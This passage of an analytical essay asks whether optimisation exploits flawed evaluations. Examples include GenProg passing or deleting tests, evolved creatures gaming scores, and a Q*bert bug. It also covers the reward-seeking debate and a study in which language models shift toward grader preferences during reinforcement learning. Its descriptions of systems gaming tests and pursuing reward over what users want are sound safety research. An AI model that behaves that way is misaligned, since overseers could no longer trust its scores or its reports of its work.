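Lehman and colleagues provide the evidence about weak search. They also advise researchers who use evolution to adopt an "adversarial mindset" and look for ways to exploit design decisions that seem harmless, especially when safety is at stake. They claim less about AI in general, offering their stories as further examples of how hard it is to predict what an incentive will produce.

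The claim about stronger search comes from writers on AI safety who borrow from computer security. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a program that takes one kilobyte of input. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs per second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might find one. The security professional in the dialogue says, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." On this view, any process that strongly favours certain outcomes can push a program into states its author never imagined, whether or not anyone is hostile.

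The same example limits what we can conclude from GenProg. A search of 400 candidates would never have found faults that rare. The faults it did find must have been common among the programs it could reach, so they are better evidence about the tests than about the power of search.

### How a small error in a score grows

Scott Garrabrant gives a mathematical version of the argument in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018). Draw some random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499. The winner is always the smallest or the largest number drawn. The top end has a tiny advantage, because 1 is 0.501 away from the target and 0 is only 0.499 away. With n numbers, the chance that the largest wins is

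1 − ½ × 0.998ⁿ

| Numbers drawn | Chance that the largest wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 40 | 54% |
| 400 | 78% |
| 4,000 | 99.98% |

If you measure the distance from 0.501 instead, the smallest number is chosen with the same probabilities. Moving the target by 0.002 therefore makes almost no difference to a choice among ten numbers, but it determines the choice among 4,000. Garrabrant stresses that any kind of optimisation has this effect, with or without an adversary.

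However, a search that covers more possibilities also covers more genuine solutions. In Long and Rinard's experiments with Prophet, a larger search space contained correct patches for more defects, but the first patch to pass the tests was less often correct. That supports the argument if "stronger" means trying more candidates against the same tests. But a search can also become stronger by using information about what good solutions look like, as Prophet did with human patches, and this may lead it away from exploits.

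### Careless tests and quick fixes

Many of the faults were slips that a second look would have caught, and people fixed them quickly. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, neural networks were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers always alternated the two, so networks evolved to ignore the objects and expect the opposite of the last result. Randomising the order solved the problem. GenProg also stopped finding exploits once Qi and colleagues had corrected its test scripts and added enough tests. On this view, the cases reflect hastily written research code, and a professional evaluation would have far fewer faults.

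An evaluation often needs more than one fix. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start, and some jumps improved almost tenfold. When he watched the creatures, he saw long poles with heavy heads that toppled over and swung their feet into the air. Krcah was building on work by Karl Sims, whose creatures had already reached high speeds by growing tall and falling over.

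William Punch ran a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put every atom at the same point in space. His physicist collaborators patched their energy model, but the next results violated a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

Professional software has such faults too. An evolved player of the Atari game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves that kept the first level from ending while it continued to score points. This raised the best score by an evolved player from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

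The objection is right about how much work most repairs take, but only once someone has noticed and understood the fault. Krcah's results looked like a success from the scores alone. The objection is also strongest for weak search, where better tests can be enough, as with GenProg. Nobody has shown how many rounds of repairs a much stronger search would need.

MIRI's dialogue distinguishes between blocking the attacks you can think of and removing the assumptions that an attack could break. A programmer might hide a file of passwords and then encrypt it, but an attacker might still get the computer to decrypt it. It is safer to store only a one-way hash, a scrambled version that can confirm a password but not reveal it. For a sorting test, restricting access to the answer file is like hiding the passwords. A test that checks the order and counts the values needs no answer file, so there is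 none to delete. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the security professional warns that a very new kind of system may have no standard protections to look up.

### Striking stories and the missing rate

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories because they were striking, and nobody counted the uneventful runs. One contributor to the forum discussion *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* goes further, writing that computer security gives credit for a weakness only when someone can demonstrate it, and that the few AI failures people have demonstrated come from toy systems.

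GenProg and the more recent searches for faster kernels were not toy examples. GenProg, for instance, exploited the tests of large programs such as PHP. The cases may have been selectively reported, but a single well-documented one is enough to show that weak search has found faults its designers missed.

It does affect the recommendation, because precautions cost something. If q is the chance that a search will exploit a certain fault, L the loss if it does and C the cost of preventing it, prevention is worthwhile when

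q × L > C

Reading the answers into memory before a run takes almost no time, so it is worth doing even if q is very small. Starting a clean virtual machine for every candidate can multiply the running time, so whether it is worthwhile depends on q unless L is enormous. The ninety anecdotes can't be used to estimate q, and ninety more would not help. The audits measure how often patches are wrong, but not how often tampering occurs.

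### Damage without selection

Some of the most alarming cases had little to do with optimisation. According to Lehman and colleagues, for example, deleting the answer files gave a candidate no advantage over its rivals. Random edits would cause such damage at about the same rate whatever the score rewarded. These cases show how badly a harness isolated the programs it ran, but they can't show what happens when a search gets stronger.

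That is a good reason to leave those cases out of the argument. The empty sorter, the Q\*bert player and Eurisko's rule H59 stay in because the flaw produced the high score in each case. The tic-tac-toe player belongs with them if its training opponents also crashed.

Even when GenProg succeeded, it often did little more than try random edits and keep the first program that passed. By Garrabrant's account this is still optimisation, because it picks an extreme result out of many. A researcher could test whether a behaviour came from selection or accident by rerunning the search with parents chosen at random and seeing whether the behaviour becomes rarer, but none of the anecdotes includes this control.

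Accidents can still be useful warnings. MIRI's dialogue quotes a security blog on companies that sent email from a made-up address at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and received the replies, including bank details. Similarly, a candidate that deletes answer files without gaining anything shows that candidates can delete them.

### Selecting programs and adjusting networks

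The most important objection for modern AI is that modern systems do not learn the way GenProg searches. GenProg copies or discards whole candidate programs, without needing to identify which part of a program produced its score.

Gradient training usually keeps one network and changes its many weights slightly. In the simplest version for reinforcement learning, the network takes action a in situation s with probability π(a|s) and then receives a total reward R. Its weights θ change by

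Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a|s)

where α sets the size of the step and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The formula contains no comparison with every possible action.

With Garrabrant's numbers, a learner that starts at 0.3 and takes small steps away from 0.499 will end at 0, because each step towards 0 raises its score. It will stay there even though 1 scores 0.002 higher. Picking the best of 4,000 random numbers between 0 and 1 would almost certainly have given a number close to 1.

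The cases in the record involve several methods:

| Method | Cases |
|---|---|
| Selecting programs, creatures or parts of networks | GenProg, the aircraft brakes, Avida, Krcah's jumpers, the tic-tac-toe player |
| Moving one network towards its best-scoring variants | The Q\*bert player |
| Adjusting a network by gradient | The agents in the gridworlds, REALab and the reset-button experiments |
| Selecting programs written by a gradient-trained model | AlphaEvolve, the kernel searches, the Darwin Gödel Machine |

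The division is less sharp than it looks. GenProg also starts from one program and makes small edits, so selection doesn't automatically search everywhere. The gridworld agents learned to stand in the bucket through gradient training, which can therefore exploit a flaw if exploration happens to reach it.

### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner accepts that training favours actions that earn reward, but denies that the trained agent will therefore pursue reward. The forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* discusses this claim. In Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever thinking came before it. Rewarding an agent for putting rubbish in a bin may strengthen its tendency to notice and pick up rubbish. The agent might later understand that pressing a button would also produce reward, yet have no inclination to press it. Turner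 compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, although most people do not care about maximising the number of their descendants.

Turner also objects to imagining every agent as a search through all possible plans for the one with the highest rating. Such an agent would look for plans that fool its evaluator, because some of those would get the highest ratings. But an agent can think of two or three plans and choose the best without looking for such a trick. Critics answer that a short list of plans is no safer than the process that produced it, and that if training went slightly wrong, the error may already be in the plans the agent thinks of.

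The writer Gwern Branwen replies with an example in the same discussion. A network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to choose left. If the experimenter stops training and swaps the levers, it continues to choose left, so it is not pursuing reward in any useful sense. Suppose the experimenter instead trains a network with a memory, swapping the levers repeatedly and showing it the rewards it has received. Once training has stopped and its weights no longer change, it may still choose the wrong lever about five times after a swap and then switch to the rewarded one. A training method that can't plan has produced a network that keeps track of where the reward is. Gwern also draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison with evolution, which can't plan either but produced people who plan how to win at Go.

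An agent that seeks reward and an agent that cares about the task can both do well in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes this point about several rival predictions, including that AIs will pursue reward and that they will have a mixture of habits suited to particular situations. Redwood Research, which published the model, defines a reward-seeking motivation as one that favours actions the AI believes will lead to high reward, which doesn't require a coherent long-term goal. Evaluators therefore can't use a high score to tell a reward-seeker from an agent that cares about the task, and need a situation in which the two would act differently.

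Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used synthetic documents to train language models to believe that the grader would reward something that conflicted with what users or developers wanted. They then measured how often the models did what each side preferred. The models' tendency to follow the grader's preference generally rose during reinforcement learning. In gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33%, and it was 86% after deliberate training in reward hacking.

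This is good evidence that what some language models believe about a grader affects what they do, and that reinforcement learning can strengthen the effect. It counts against any claim that training never produces reward-seeking. But the 86% comes from a model that researchers trained to exploit rewards, so it is weak evidence of how far ordinary training would go. Unlike GenProg's candidates, language models have been trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning has something to strengthen.

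### Three conclusions of different strength

People draw at least three conclusions from the cases, and the evidence for them is very unequal:

- A search will find a flaw near its starting point.
- A search will find flaws wherever they are.
- A capable system will seek flaws.

The cases support the claim that a weak optimiser will probably find a nearby flaw, given enough tries. A flaw is near if the search needs to get only a few choices right to reach it, or if many different changes lead to it. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici saw a harmless example of the second kind when they evolved small robots to drive towards a light. The textbook design needs a delicate balance between the wheels, and very few of the possible settings produce it. Far more settings make a robot spin towards the light, and many of the robots evolved to do that. Similarly, a search is more likely to find a program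 that does nothing than a correct repair, because there are so many ways to break a program.

Weak search can sometimes find solutions that take more than a few edits. In Avida, a function for comparing two numbers evolved in about half of the populations and used between 17 and 43 instructions. Two of the successful lines went through mutations that halved their fitness. But the other populations never evolved the function, and anecdotes about search don't include the flaws it missed.

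The cases can't show that flaws are everywhere, because they include only flaws that somebody found. GenProg also couldn't find exploits that need many coordinated edits. Language models can find more of them, but no finite search covers everything. People played Q\*bert for decades, and as far as anyone knows, none of them had found the bug that made the score rise uncontrollably.

GenProg, Avida and the braking programs don't support the claim that a capable system will seek flaws, because none of them represented their evaluators. The evidence has to come from systems that can represent their evaluators, and it is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found models that favoured the grader. But Claude Opus 5.5 recognised the faulty tests in Vaid's experiment and never cheated, so recognising a flaw doesn't compel a system to exploit it.

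Even without this last claim, there is reason to design an evaluation as if against an adversary, because flaws within a system's reach may raise its score and a more capable system can reach more of them. If a system might also seek flaws, stronger checks are only part of the answer. In its dialogue, MIRI argues that nobody should run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, and Arbital's *AI safety mindset* describes the task as configuring a system so that it isn't adversarial. GenProg can't be configured that way because it has only a candidate's score to guide its search.
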